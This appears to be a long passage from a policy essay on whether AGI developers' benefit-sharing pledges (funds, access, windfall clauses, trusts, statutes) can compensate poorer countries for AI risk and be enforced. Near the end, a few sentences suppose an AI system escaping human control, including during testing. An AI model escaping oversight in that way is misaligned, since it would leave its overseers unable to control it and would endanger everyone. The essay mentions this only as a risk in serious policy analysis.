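### Other offers

The announced regional plans are larger. In April 2025 an AI summit in Rwanda resolved to create a $60 billion fund for Africa. The UN report lists this among several recent announcements and warns that some were made without identifying where the money would come from.

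The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a separate plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in February 2026. It aims to mobilise up to $10 billion, and "mobilise" usually covers loans and private investment as well as grants. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the initiative will start in five countries. In October the two organisations were still working out how to move "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

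Companies announced the largest sums at the New Delhi summit. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to poorer countries. Leading developers also promised to test their models in more languages. Governments endorsed a declaration that mentions a charter for spreading AI widely, but the charter is voluntary and commits nobody to spending a set amount.

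China has offered poorer countries a new organisation and free models. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). China has also promised training workshops, but it does not appear to have published a budget for helping poorer countries through the new body. Chinese companies may already have contributed more by publishing open weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, let anyone download and run many of their models without paying a fee.

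Some company programmes target particular countries. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is $50,000 per clinic, or $5 per person if each clinic serves 10,000 people. Anthropic has offered AI training to up to 2,000 Rwandan teachers, with a year's access to its Claude models.

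### Gifts, sales and free trials

A baker who sells you a loaf benefits you but doesn't compensate you for anything. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, similarly distinguish the spread of AI's benefits through markets from deliberate sharing. Asking what the provider gives up helps show whether an offer could count as compensation.

Many offers to countries are sales. Through OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, OpenAI helps governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT for their citizens. In return, it expects partner countries to invest in its own data-centre project. The US Export-Import Bank lends foreign buyers money to buy American products. Dennis and colleagues found that it authorised nearly $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Most of Microsoft's $50 billion is an investment, since the company can charge for the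 use of the data centres it builds.

Free trials are harder to classify. In November 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, a basic plan that normally cost 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month, free for a year to people in India who signed up. Google gave 18 months of a more expensive plan to customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network. Both companies presumably hope that many of these people will pay later, though the users benefit whatever the motive. But the companies can end these offers when they choose, and they have far more reason to make them in India, with 1.4 billion people, than in South Sudan, with 12 million.

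Low prices can also be profitable. Dennis and colleagues noted that in January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. They pointed out that Netflix and Microsoft already charged less in some countries because it made them more money. OpenAI introduced its cheap plan for India in August 2025.

The clinics in Rwanda are closer to a gift, because OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are paying for something patients there could not have bought. Open weights are also partly a gift. The company that releases them hopes to attract developers and customers, but it can't take the model back from someone who has downloaded it.

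Hansson's test of a fair system of risks counts all the advantages a person gets from the system, including those from AI she buys. If cheap AI doubles a farmer's income, she has gained from AI's development even though the developer made a profit. But she would have gained this without any pledge. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI widely anyway. Only benefits beyond what markets would provide can be credited to a pledge.

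### What is access worth?

Someone who lives on $1,000 a year would never spend $240, nearly a quarter of her income, on a chatbot, so a free $20-a-month subscription is worth less than $240 a year to her. If the most she would pay is $1 a month, it is worth $12 a year, and she would need it for 150 years to receive the $1,800 price of a 1% risk.

Access to AI would be worth nothing to many people. About a third of humanity is offline, and more than 600 million people have no electricity. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37% of people used the internet in 2023. Dennis and colleagues cite a study of the region that found 47% of people in cities had internet access, compared with only 12% in the countryside.

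The girl in Azerbaijan is better placed, because nearly nine in ten people in her country use the internet and almost everyone has electricity. Her difficulty may be language. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises evidence from a UN scientific panel that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that people can bypass its safety protections more easily in some of them. A chatbot may give worse medical advice in Azerbaijani than in English.

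People can also benefit from AI without using it themselves. In 2025 the Indian government sent 38 million farmers AI forecasts of the monsoon to help them decide when to plant. The forecasts came by text message, so farmers needed only a basic phone. In Nairobi, OpenAI worked with Penda Health, a chain of clinics, on a tool that warned staff of possible mistakes. Across almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards, so it isn't clear how much the tool improved their health.

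Tools like these could compensate for risk better than a subscription if they made a villager less likely to die young. Nobody has yet shown an effect large enough to offset even a 1% risk from AGI. Any such effect would depend on clinics having drugs, staff and electricity. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made a similar point in a United Nations statement: "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

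Some people at risk from AGI development can't use the leading models. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, which together have more than a fifth of the world's people. Sanctions, security concerns and those governments' own restrictions explain much of this, and people in China have good models of their own. But people in the excluded countries face the same danger from an American company's AGI as Americans do, and they would get nothing from a commitment to provide access only where the company already offers its models.

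Access can also make a country dependent on the provider. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN panel warned that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they rely on. Dennis and colleagues add that a country that has planned around free access could end up worse off than before if the provider withdraws it, and that the provider could threaten withdrawal to demand political favours. Cash doesn't carry this risk once the recipient has spent it, for example on a roof.

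### Could access add to the danger?

Compensating people for the risks of AI by giving them access to it is odd because a strong AI model, unlike money, might help someone make a biological weapon.

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways sharing could increase risk. It could give more people the means to cause harm, and it could help more developers reach the front of the field, where competition may push them to cut back on safety tests. They think the harm could outweigh all the international benefits.

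Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model. A villager who lives on $1,000 a year gains $50 worth of better forecasts and medical advice over her life, but the chance of a catastrophe rises by 0.05 percentage points. Under the fair-bet formula, that extra risk is equivalent to losing about $90, so the release leaves her about $40 worse off. Her neighbour, who has no phone and gets none of the benefit, is worse off by the full $90. These invented numbers illustrate how easily a small increase in risk could cancel out a modest benefit.

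People in poorer countries could be allowed to use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. The developer could then block dangerous requests and cut off users who misuse it. Dennis and colleagues favour this "structured access" for the riskiest models, because nobody can recall open weights once they have spread. But the developer could also cut off a country that has fallen out of favour, which makes this access a less dependable form of compensation than open weights.

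This conflict is mildest for tools that don't need the strongest models. A monsoon forecast can't help anyone build a weapon, and a narrow tool for clinics adds little danger. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with such low-risk projects, along with basic internet infrastructure. These are also the projects most likely to reach poor people, so there is little reason to delay them while governments argue about frontier models.

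### How similar promises turned out

Wendy Hall, who sat on the advisory body that recommended the UN fund, warned that without such a fund the world risked going "down the same route as we did with climate change" (Inquirer, *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*). Climate finance is one of several cases in which richer countries or companies promised to share money or technology with the rest of the world.

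| Promise | What poorer countries were to get | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed minerals (1982) | A fair share of the income from mining in international waters | Nothing so far |
| Climate finance (2009) | $100 billion a year by 2020 | $83 billion in 2020, $90 billion in 2021 and $116 billion in 2022 |
| WHO influenza framework (2011) | Help with preparing for a pandemic, paid for by companies at $28 million a year, and about a tenth of pandemic flu vaccines | Most of the money, but no flu pandemic has tested the vaccine promise |
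| COVAX (2020) | 2 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine by the end of 2021 | About 900 million by then, and nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 |

COVAX was a scheme for buying Covid-19 vaccines jointly and sharing them fairly among countries. It failed to meet its target on time mainly because rich countries also bought vaccines for themselves. By mid-November 2020, countries with 14% of the world's people had reserved just over half of the doses that manufacturers had sold in advance. COVAX was slower to raise money, so it placed its orders later. It also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped exporting vaccines for most of 2021 when its own cases surged. Later, donors sent many doses that were close to expiry. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason.

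COVAX still saved many lives, but poorer countries got vaccines late. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while some rich countries were giving third doses. An access commitment for AGI could fail in the same way. If a new model could defend computers against a wave of AI cyberattacks, its home government would probably want to protect its own hospitals and banks first.

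Rich countries made the climate promise jointly at a summit in Copenhagen in 2009. They didn't agree how much each would pay, so no single country had broken its word when the total fell short. They also didn't define what would count. About 70% of the public money in 2022 came as loans, most of which the recipients have to repay. Oxfam, which counts only the value of the help in each loan and discounts projects that have little to do with climate, put the true figure for 2022 at no more than $35 billion, instead of $116 billion. Money that recipients have to repay would not compensate them for the risks of AGI development.

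The seabed promise had a much stronger legal basis. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the minerals beneath international waters the "common heritage of mankind", and an international authority in Jamaica is supposed to share the income from them fairly. The original terms also obliged mining companies to transfer technology to poorer countries. The United States and other industrial countries objected, and a new agreement in 1994 removed that duty before anyone had mined anything. OpenAI likewise weakened and then dropped its profit cap before the cap had paid out.

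Commercial mining does not appear to have begun in the area the authority controls, so there is no income to share. In April 2025 a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied to the US government for permission to mine there under American law. The United States never joined the convention, so a company with an American licence might sell the minerals without paying the authority.

### The virus and the vaccine

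The influenza framework worked better because poorer countries had something that vaccine makers needed. Laboratories around the world send flu viruses to the World Health Organization (WHO), which passes them on to vaccine makers. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu, complaining that companies would use its viruses to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford.

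After four years of negotiation, countries agreed to keep sharing viruses, and companies that used the WHO's network agreed to pay for it. Large manufacturers sign contracts with the WHO that reserve part of their future pandemic vaccines, some to be donated and some to be sold at affordable prices. Because the contracts are signed before a pandemic, the WHO would not have to wait behind earlier buyers. A government could still block exports, as India did in 2021, and no one will know whether the contracts hold until there is a pandemic.

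The WHO's members adopted a broader pandemic agreement in May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO as they produce them, including at least 10% of production as a donation. But countries left the detailed rules for exchanging samples and products to an annex, due by May 2026, and the agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex. The United States, which has left the WHO, is not taking part.

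### What the better-kept promises shared

Gavi used vaccine bonds to solve the problem of money arriving late. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, Gavi spends the proceeds immediately, and the governments' later payments repay the investors. According to the UN report, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Because the pledges are legal debts to a body that owes money to bondholders, governments would find them much harder to break than promises made at a summit.

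France and several other countries added a small charge to airline tickets, much of which goes to Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006. Passengers pay it whenever they fly, so governments don't have to renew a pledge each year.

The UN report suggests the ticket charge as inspiration for the contribution it proposes from technology companies. But the charge was reliable in large part because the law required airlines to collect it. Technology companies would choose whether to donate, so their contributions would be less reliable.

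Another of the UN's models, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 without binding donors in the same way. It ties its grants to results, and affected communities sit on its board, which helps donors trust that the money does some good. But it has to ask donors for more money every three years. In November 2025 it sought $18 billion and received pledges of $11.3 billion.

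Under the vaccine bonds, the ticket charge and the influenza contracts, specific governments or companies owed set amounts, and they accepted the duty before the money or vaccines were due. The climate promise had neither feature. Governments usually miss even clear individual targets if nothing binds them. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

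A similar access commitment might require a developer to reserve 1% of its computing power each year for clinics and schools in listed countries, under a 20-year contract. The hard part would be getting a developer to sign. India can offer hundreds of millions of customers, and a few countries have minerals that chipmakers need, but a poor country with neither has much less to bargain with. It also lacks the leverage Indonesia had from being able to withhold virus samples, because its people can't refuse their share of the risk from AGI until someone pays them.

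## Could anyone enforce these pledges?

A country with little bargaining power may still receive a promise, but it then needs someone to make the developer keep it. Most of the people at risk from AGI could not go to court themselves, so a charity, a shareholder or a public official would have to do it for them.

### When the money arrives

Suppose you buy a $2 lottery ticket and promise your sister half of any prize. You mean it, and the promise costs you about a dollar. Then you win $10 million. Keeping your word now costs $5 million, and you have debts, a spouse who wants to spend the money, and a good lawyer who could contest the promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that a plan that suited someone when they made it no longer suits them when they have to carry it out.

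The windfall clause has this problem on a huge scale. In the example of the company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, signing in 2019 costs $649 million on average, but once the windfall arrives the company owes $488 billion a year. It could spend $1 billion a year on lawyers to escape the debt, which is only 0.2% of what it would owe. It would also care less about its reputation by then, because a company whose machines do most of the work and have no serious rivals needs much less goodwill than a young company trying to hire researchers and win customers.

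The people in charge may have changed too, and they may have respectable reasons for breaking the promise. They could argue that the money would do more good in safety research, or that paying it would let a less careful rival get ahead. OpenAI similarly cited its need for capital and the rise of strong competitors when it replaced its profit cap, and it may well have been sincere. But the girl in Azerbaijan can't plan her life around a promise that lasts only until the company finds a good reason to change it.

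A developer can't fix an unreliable pledge by promising more. If the developer has only a one-in-four chance of keeping its word, someone who lives on $1,000 a year would need a promise of $7,200, instead of $1,800, to compensate for a 1% risk. But the larger promise costs more to keep, so the developer is more likely to break it.

### Suing on a promise

American and English courts don't normally enforce a promise to make a gift, because a contract requires each side to give or promise something in return. American courts sometimes make an exception for charities. In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College in Pennsylvania $5,000, payable after her death, for a fund in her name. She paid $1,000 early and then changed her mind about the rest. The college sued her estate, and in 1927 New York's highest court ruled in its favour, because by accepting the first payment the college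 had taken on a duty to set up the fund. Some states, but not all, now enforce charitable pledges even if the charity has done nothing in return.

A company's wording can determine in advance whether a pledge is enforceable. Anthropic's founders told investors that their pledges were voluntary and revocable, so a charity would struggle to argue that it had a right to the money. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly contrast two schemes for rich donors. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise more than half their wealth, is not binding, whereas the Founders Pledge is a binding commitment by technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares.

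If a developer broke a windfall clause, the distributor that had signed it could sue, but a member of the public probably could not. Someone outside a contract can enforce it only if the parties meant to give them that right, and courts are reluctant to find such a right in a contract that benefits the public in general. The clause could give everyone on earth a right to sue, but few companies would agree to face that many possible plaintiffs.

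She would therefore depend on the distributor. The parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so a distributor run by the developer's friends could forgive most of the debt. She would need a distributor with its own money and lawyers, and with directors the developer did not choose.

A developer could also try to shrink the bill, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways of doing so:

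- **Moving profits to a subsidiary.** The clause could count the profits of the whole group of companies, wherever they arise.
- **Paying out the money as dividends first.** Companies may pay dividends only from what is left after accounting for their debts, and a binding windfall clause creates a debt.
- **Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed.** The seller would owe a share of the sale price. Suppose an AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds of whatever it earns. Shareholders would get $1 trillion by keeping it, and they would need a sale price of at least $3 trillion to do as well.

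The answer about sales assumes that the AI sells for what it is worth. If the same investors owned the buyer, they could pay $1 trillion for an AI worth $3 trillion. They would keep a third of the price after the clause took its share, plus the $2 trillion discount, and would end up with about $2.3 trillion instead of $1 trillion. A court might call this fraud, but it would first have to decide what the only AI of its kind was worth.

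Even without trickery, a developer that spends all its income on research and computing power has no profit to share, however powerful it becomes. In their shorter paper, O'Keefe and colleagues write that careful drafting could close some of these gaps, but that the clause probably can't stop a company that deliberately ignores its legal commitments.

### Can directors promise so much?

Shareholders might object that the directors had no right to give away the company's money. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets companies donate to charity but requires the gifts to be reasonable. Its courts have used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a rough guide, which they apply loosely. In the one Delaware case on the point, a company was paying for a museum, and the two sides disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of its net income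 or more than 15%. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right.

In the 2060 example, the company would donate 9.8% of its profits, just within the guideline. But a company with profits equal to 16% of gross world product would have to donate about 30% of them.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, and the options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for the head of a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth, and their expected value was modest. Similarly, a windfall clause looks extravagant once the company has earned the windfall, but its expected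 cost was modest when the company agreed to it.

This is a good argument for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but it is weaker for today's leading developers because their expected cost is much higher. It also protects only a binding promise. A company that has signed a contract owes the distributor the money, but if it has only announced an intention, each payment is a new gift, and shareholders can ask whether it is reasonable once its size is known. Keeping a pledge voluntary gives a developer flexibility but makes the pledge easier for its shareholders to challenge.

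Chinese company law is more favorable to such pledges. Companies are supposed to bear social responsibilities, and some local governments reward corporate donors. O'Keefe and colleagues, who stress that they are not experts in Chinese law, describe this duty as an aspiration that nobody can enforce. A Chinese developer might find it easier to make a pledge, but that would not help anyone enforce it.

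None of these rules gives the girl a case, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Even if she owned a share, corporate law would help her complain that the directors had given away too much, but her complaint is that they gave too little.

### Who can sue a public benefit corporation?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Shareholders can sue directors who fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose, but only if they own, alone or together, at least either 2% of its shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth.

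At the public offering price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares. For someone who lives on $1,000 a year, that is 2,000 years' income. OpenAI isn't on a stock exchange yet, so the 2% rule applies, and a shareholder would need a $17 billion stake at a valuation of $850 billion.

A charity could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares and sue with people like the girl in mind. It would have to prove that the directors had failed to weigh the interests of the people the company affects. Delaware courts generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, and directors have no direct legal duty to those people. No court appears to have ordered a public benefit corporation to pay people for a risk.

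Shareholders can also vote to give up the status, as xAI's did. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can prevent this at their own companies, but the public cannot.

### A lawyer for all of humanity

The rules are stricter once money belongs to a charity. Its directors must use the money for the charity's purpose and can't divide it among themselves. In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing these rules, because a charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue.

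The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". She is elected by the voters of Delaware, a state with about a million people. A beneficiary can write to Jennings, or ask California's attorney general for permission to sue in California's name, but neither official has to act on the request.

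*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, urged the two attorneys general to reject OpenAI's plan to give its nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Public Citizen argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit business since at least November 2023. The attorneys general let a version of the plan go ahead in October 2025, with conditions.

Jennings had opened her review a year earlier, when OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. She hired independent lawyers and financial advisers and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI dropped the plan under pressure from the two of them. The California Attorney General (2025) then signed an agreement with OpenAI that a San Francisco court can enforce. The table lists the main conditions the two states obtained and the weak point of each.

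| Condition | Weak point |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors | The nonprofit's board can give up the special shares that carry this power |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not investors' returns | Investors' returns still count in every other decision |
| A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model | Only its chair must stay off the company's board |
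| California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a headquarters outside the state | The agreement gives the attorney general no veto, so he would have to go to court |
| The company gives the nonprofit free access to its models, research and staff when it reasonably needs them | The nonprofit decides what to do with them, and people abroad have no claim |

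Critics thought these conditions left the business in charge. Experts and campaigners quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) saw many ways the for-profit company could end up making the decisions. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

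Weissman has a point, particularly since almost the same people sit on both boards. Both states did require that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety chair, serve only on its board. The attorneys general probably also saved the nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors, which no private critic had managed to do.

They did much less for anyone hoping to be paid. They let the nonprofit exchange its claim on everything above the profit cap for about a quarter of the shares, on the understanding that the terms were financially fair to it. None of the 28 terms in the Californian agreement sets an amount or a date for payments to the public. The agreement does commit OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, and it mentions jobs and tax revenue there. That is natural for an official whom Californians elect, but "all of humanity" can't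 vote for its representative. The girl couldn't complain in the San Francisco court either, because only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the agreement, and together they can end it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $44 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued as a donor, accusing its leaders of abandoning its mission for profit. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time of the trial he had two claims left, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The first means misusing money given for a charitable purpose, and the second means keeping a gain that rightly belongs to someone else.

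Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Michigan Public (2026) put the sum at up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, which is more than the nonprofit's whole stake was worth in October 2025. He also wanted the court to remove Sam Altman and dismantle the for-profit company.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his money without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. They also argued that he had sued too late, because the limit was three years and OpenAI had set up its for-profit company in 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He claimed that this investment had made OpenAI remove its profit caps, although OpenAI did not formally abolish them until October 2025. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, twice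 refused to end the case over timing and left the question to the jury.

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict on 18 May 2026 was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, 2026).

Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and promised to take it to a federal appeals court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on competition law. No appeals court appears to have overturned the verdict since. A separate case by two of Musk's companies against OpenAI goes to trial in March 2027, but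 it concerns competition between chatbots.

The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce a pledge privately. Musk, the world's richest man, had helped found OpenAI and given it millions, but he still lost before the jury reached the main question. The time limit is a particular problem when a company abandons a promise gradually, as OpenAI did with its profit cap. A plaintiff may be unable to show any loss at the first step, but may miss the deadline by waiting for the last. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over charitable assets, but Bonta declined to join Musk's case.

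A victory for Musk would not have established that anyone deserved compensation for risk, either. When his lawyers asked what their witness Stuart Russell could discuss, Gonzalez Rogers kept existential risk out of the trial. The money would have gone to the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors would still have decided how to spend it.

### From a press release to a treaty

The next table ranks six ways of making a pledge, from the weakest to the potentially strongest.

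| Form of pledge | Who could enforce it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Usually nobody | A change of mind |
| Clause in the company's charter | Shareholders | A vote to amend it, or a move to a place with different laws |
| Signed contract | The organisation that signed it | A friendly renegotiation, or accounting that hides profit |
| Shares already given to an independent trustee | The trustee, as their owner | New shares that dilute the stake, or seizure by a state |
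| Statute | The government, and citizens if the law allows it | Repeal, budget cuts, or developers moving abroad |
| Treaty | Other governments | Countries that refuse to join, or that leave |

A public statement has some legal force. Regulators can punish a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue if a false statement cost them money. But neither regulators nor investors would be trying to make the company pay the girl.

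A charter clause is stronger because directors have to follow it, though in Delaware the board and a majority of the voting shares can normally change it. They can also move the company's legal home to another state. Tesla's shareholders voted to move to Texas in 2024, a few months after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package. A clause is much safer if an outsider has to approve any change. OpenAI's nonprofit has that power over the company's stated mission, and a similar veto could protect a promise to pay.

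A trustee who already owns shares can sell or vote them, and the company would have to go to court to get them back, whereas under a contract the distributor must sue if the company does nothing. The Foundation comes fairly close to this design, except that the boards overlap. Anthropic's fund is further away, because the company still owns it and its board decides what to pay out.

The company could still shrink the trustee's stake by issuing new shares. If it doubled the number of shares, a 5% stake would become 2.5%. This does no harm if new investors pay a fair price, since the company is then worth twice as much. But if insiders get the new shares for almost nothing, the trustee's stake loses about half its value. To prevent this, the trustee would need a right to buy new shares on the same terms, or a veto over issuing them cheaply.

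A government could take the shares. The US constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it seizes, but the government can also freeze assets without paying for them. After the Taliban took power in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York. A trust for the whole world would be safer if it kept its assets in several countries. Unlike a voluntary pledge, ownership can also give investors access to international arbitration. The United States and Azerbaijan have an investment treaty, so an Azerbaijani investor could bring a claim if the US government seized its American shares.

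A statute doesn't need the developer's agreement and can apply to every company in the country, including those that promised nothing. But later politicians can change it. In 2016 the formula in Alaska's law would have paid each resident about $2,050 from the state's oil fund. The governor vetoed roughly half the money, so residents received $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that the legislature and governor were free to decide the amount each year. Those residents could at least vote against the governor at the next election, but the girl couldn't vote against American politicians who repealed a law that paid her.

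A treaty could be the strongest form of pledge. It could cover developers in every country that joined, so a company would gain less by moving, and it could bind a government that wanted to keep all the gains at home. But treaties mostly give rights to states. The girl could complain to the European Court of Human Rights about Azerbaijan's government, because Azerbaijan belongs to that system, but not about a company in California. The countries that matter most may also stay out, as the United States did with the convention on seabed mining.

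For her, shares held by an independent trustee may therefore be worth more than a statute or a treaty, at least until the leading AI countries agree to one. The forms also work better together. A developer could give shares to a trustee now and sign a contract to give more later, and a statute could stop the company from diluting them.

### A developer stronger than the courts

The discussion so far assumes that the developer obeys the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that any company whose windfall was big enough for it to owe a large sum would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers, or use its AI to find arguments that no human lawyer could answer.

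They suggest that the contract name a country with reliable courts and make the company pay the distributor's legal fees. They also suggest that the distributor own part of the company and have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. These precautions are sensible against a company that wants to win its case, but they do nothing about a company that can ignore the verdict, or a government that has taken over the developer and controls the courts.

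Enforcement would be even harder if an AI system had escaped human control, because the system would not be a party to any contract and the people who signed the contracts might no longer control any of the money.

The most useful answer is to transfer assets early, while courts still work and the developer still depends on outside investors, staff and electricity suppliers. Suppose a trust for everyone on earth receives its shares today and sells 5% of its remaining shares each year to pay for clinics and schools. After ten years it has sold about 40% of the shares. If the developer then stops obeying the law, the trust loses the other 60%, but people keep the clinics and schools. A windfall clause that had not yet paid out would have given them nothing.

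Transferring control early could do more, because it could stop a developer from becoming that powerful. Trustees with enough votes could replace reckless directors, and a body like OpenAI's safety committee could block the release of a dangerous model. These powers work only while the company's staff and the people who run its data centres carry out the decisions. The trustees and committee members would also have to act in time, perhaps against the advice of everyone who stands to get rich. A dangerous system might also escape during testing, before anyone had asked the committee to approve its release.

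A developer is unlikely to hand over enough shares and votes to remove the danger completely, since it would then have little reason to build AGI. It may one day be able to defend whatever it keeps against any court. In that case, the girl would still have a school the trust had already built, but no way to collect the rest of what the developer owed her.

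## Would sharing the gains make AGI development safer?

A pledge to share the gains from AGI could affect how carefully a developer behaves, even if the developer later ignores it. Developers might be less reckless if the pledge leaves them with less to win. But it could also increase the danger by helping them persuade voters and regulators to let them continue developing AGI.

### A smaller prize

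Suppose two companies are racing to build AGI, and the first to finish will dominate the world economy. Each would like to spend six more months on testing, but whichever does so will probably lose. If the winner had to give most of its fortune to causes both companies care about, losing would matter less, and each would have less reason to skip the extra testing.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models this argument mathematically by adding a windfall clause to an older model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm starts with a capability that determines how fast it could build AGI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it would avoid disaster if it won. Precautions take time, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm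 with the highest score wins.

If the winner avoids disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get something between 0 and 1, depending on *e*, or "enmity", which measures how much firms mind losing. If *e* is 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much to a firm as its own. If there is a disaster, everybody gets 0.

Suppose *e* is 0.5, and both firms know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing safety slightly below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking would give the rival a payoff of about *s* − 0.2, and losing would give it 0.5*s*. The two payoffs are equal when *s* is 0.4. If the leader chose a higher *s*, the rival would cut its own safety and win. So the leader chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

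Now suppose the winner must donate half its prize, and both firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents, whoever donates it. Winning is then worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9, and losing is worth (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.65. Losing is now worth 72% as much as winning, up from 50%, so the rival has less reason to skimp on safety. The leader can raise its safety to 0.72 and still win. The leader's average payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65, and the rival's rises from 0.2 to 0.47.

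A small pledge would do little in this example:

| Share of the prize that the winner donates | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 50% | 28% |
| About 65% | None |

Anthropic's fund holds 5% of the company, and the illustrative windfall clause takes about 10% of a $5 trillion profit.

### When would firms sign?

In the model, the clause takes effect only if every firm signs it, so each firm compares a world where everyone has signed with one where nobody has.

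Suppose firms decide whether to adopt the clause before anyone knows who will lead. If the winner must donate the entire prize, winning is worth no more than losing, so every firm can be completely safe without giving up anything by losing the race. Each firm then gets only the value it places on the donated money. Without the clause, it gets its average payoff from a dangerous race. The table applies the formulas of Bova and colleagues to races of different sizes, with *e* at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

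| Number of firms | Chance of disaster without the clause | Least value of a donated dollar at which firms would sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 58 cents |
| 3 | 32% | 46 cents |
| 5 | 45% | 33 cents |
| 10 | 65% | 19 cents |

Firms are more willing to sign a benefit-sharing pledge when the race is more dangerous, because they are giving up a prize that a disaster would probably have destroyed anyway. They are also more willing if losing bothers them more or if their capabilities are closer. With five firms, they might sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the money than see it go to charity.

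A firm that already knows it is ahead may also want to sign. In the earlier two-firm example, the leader would gain from a suitable clause if it valued a donated dollar at 29 cents or more. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed early would rarely want to withdraw during the race, though the leader would probably want weaker terms.

### What could go wrong with the argument?

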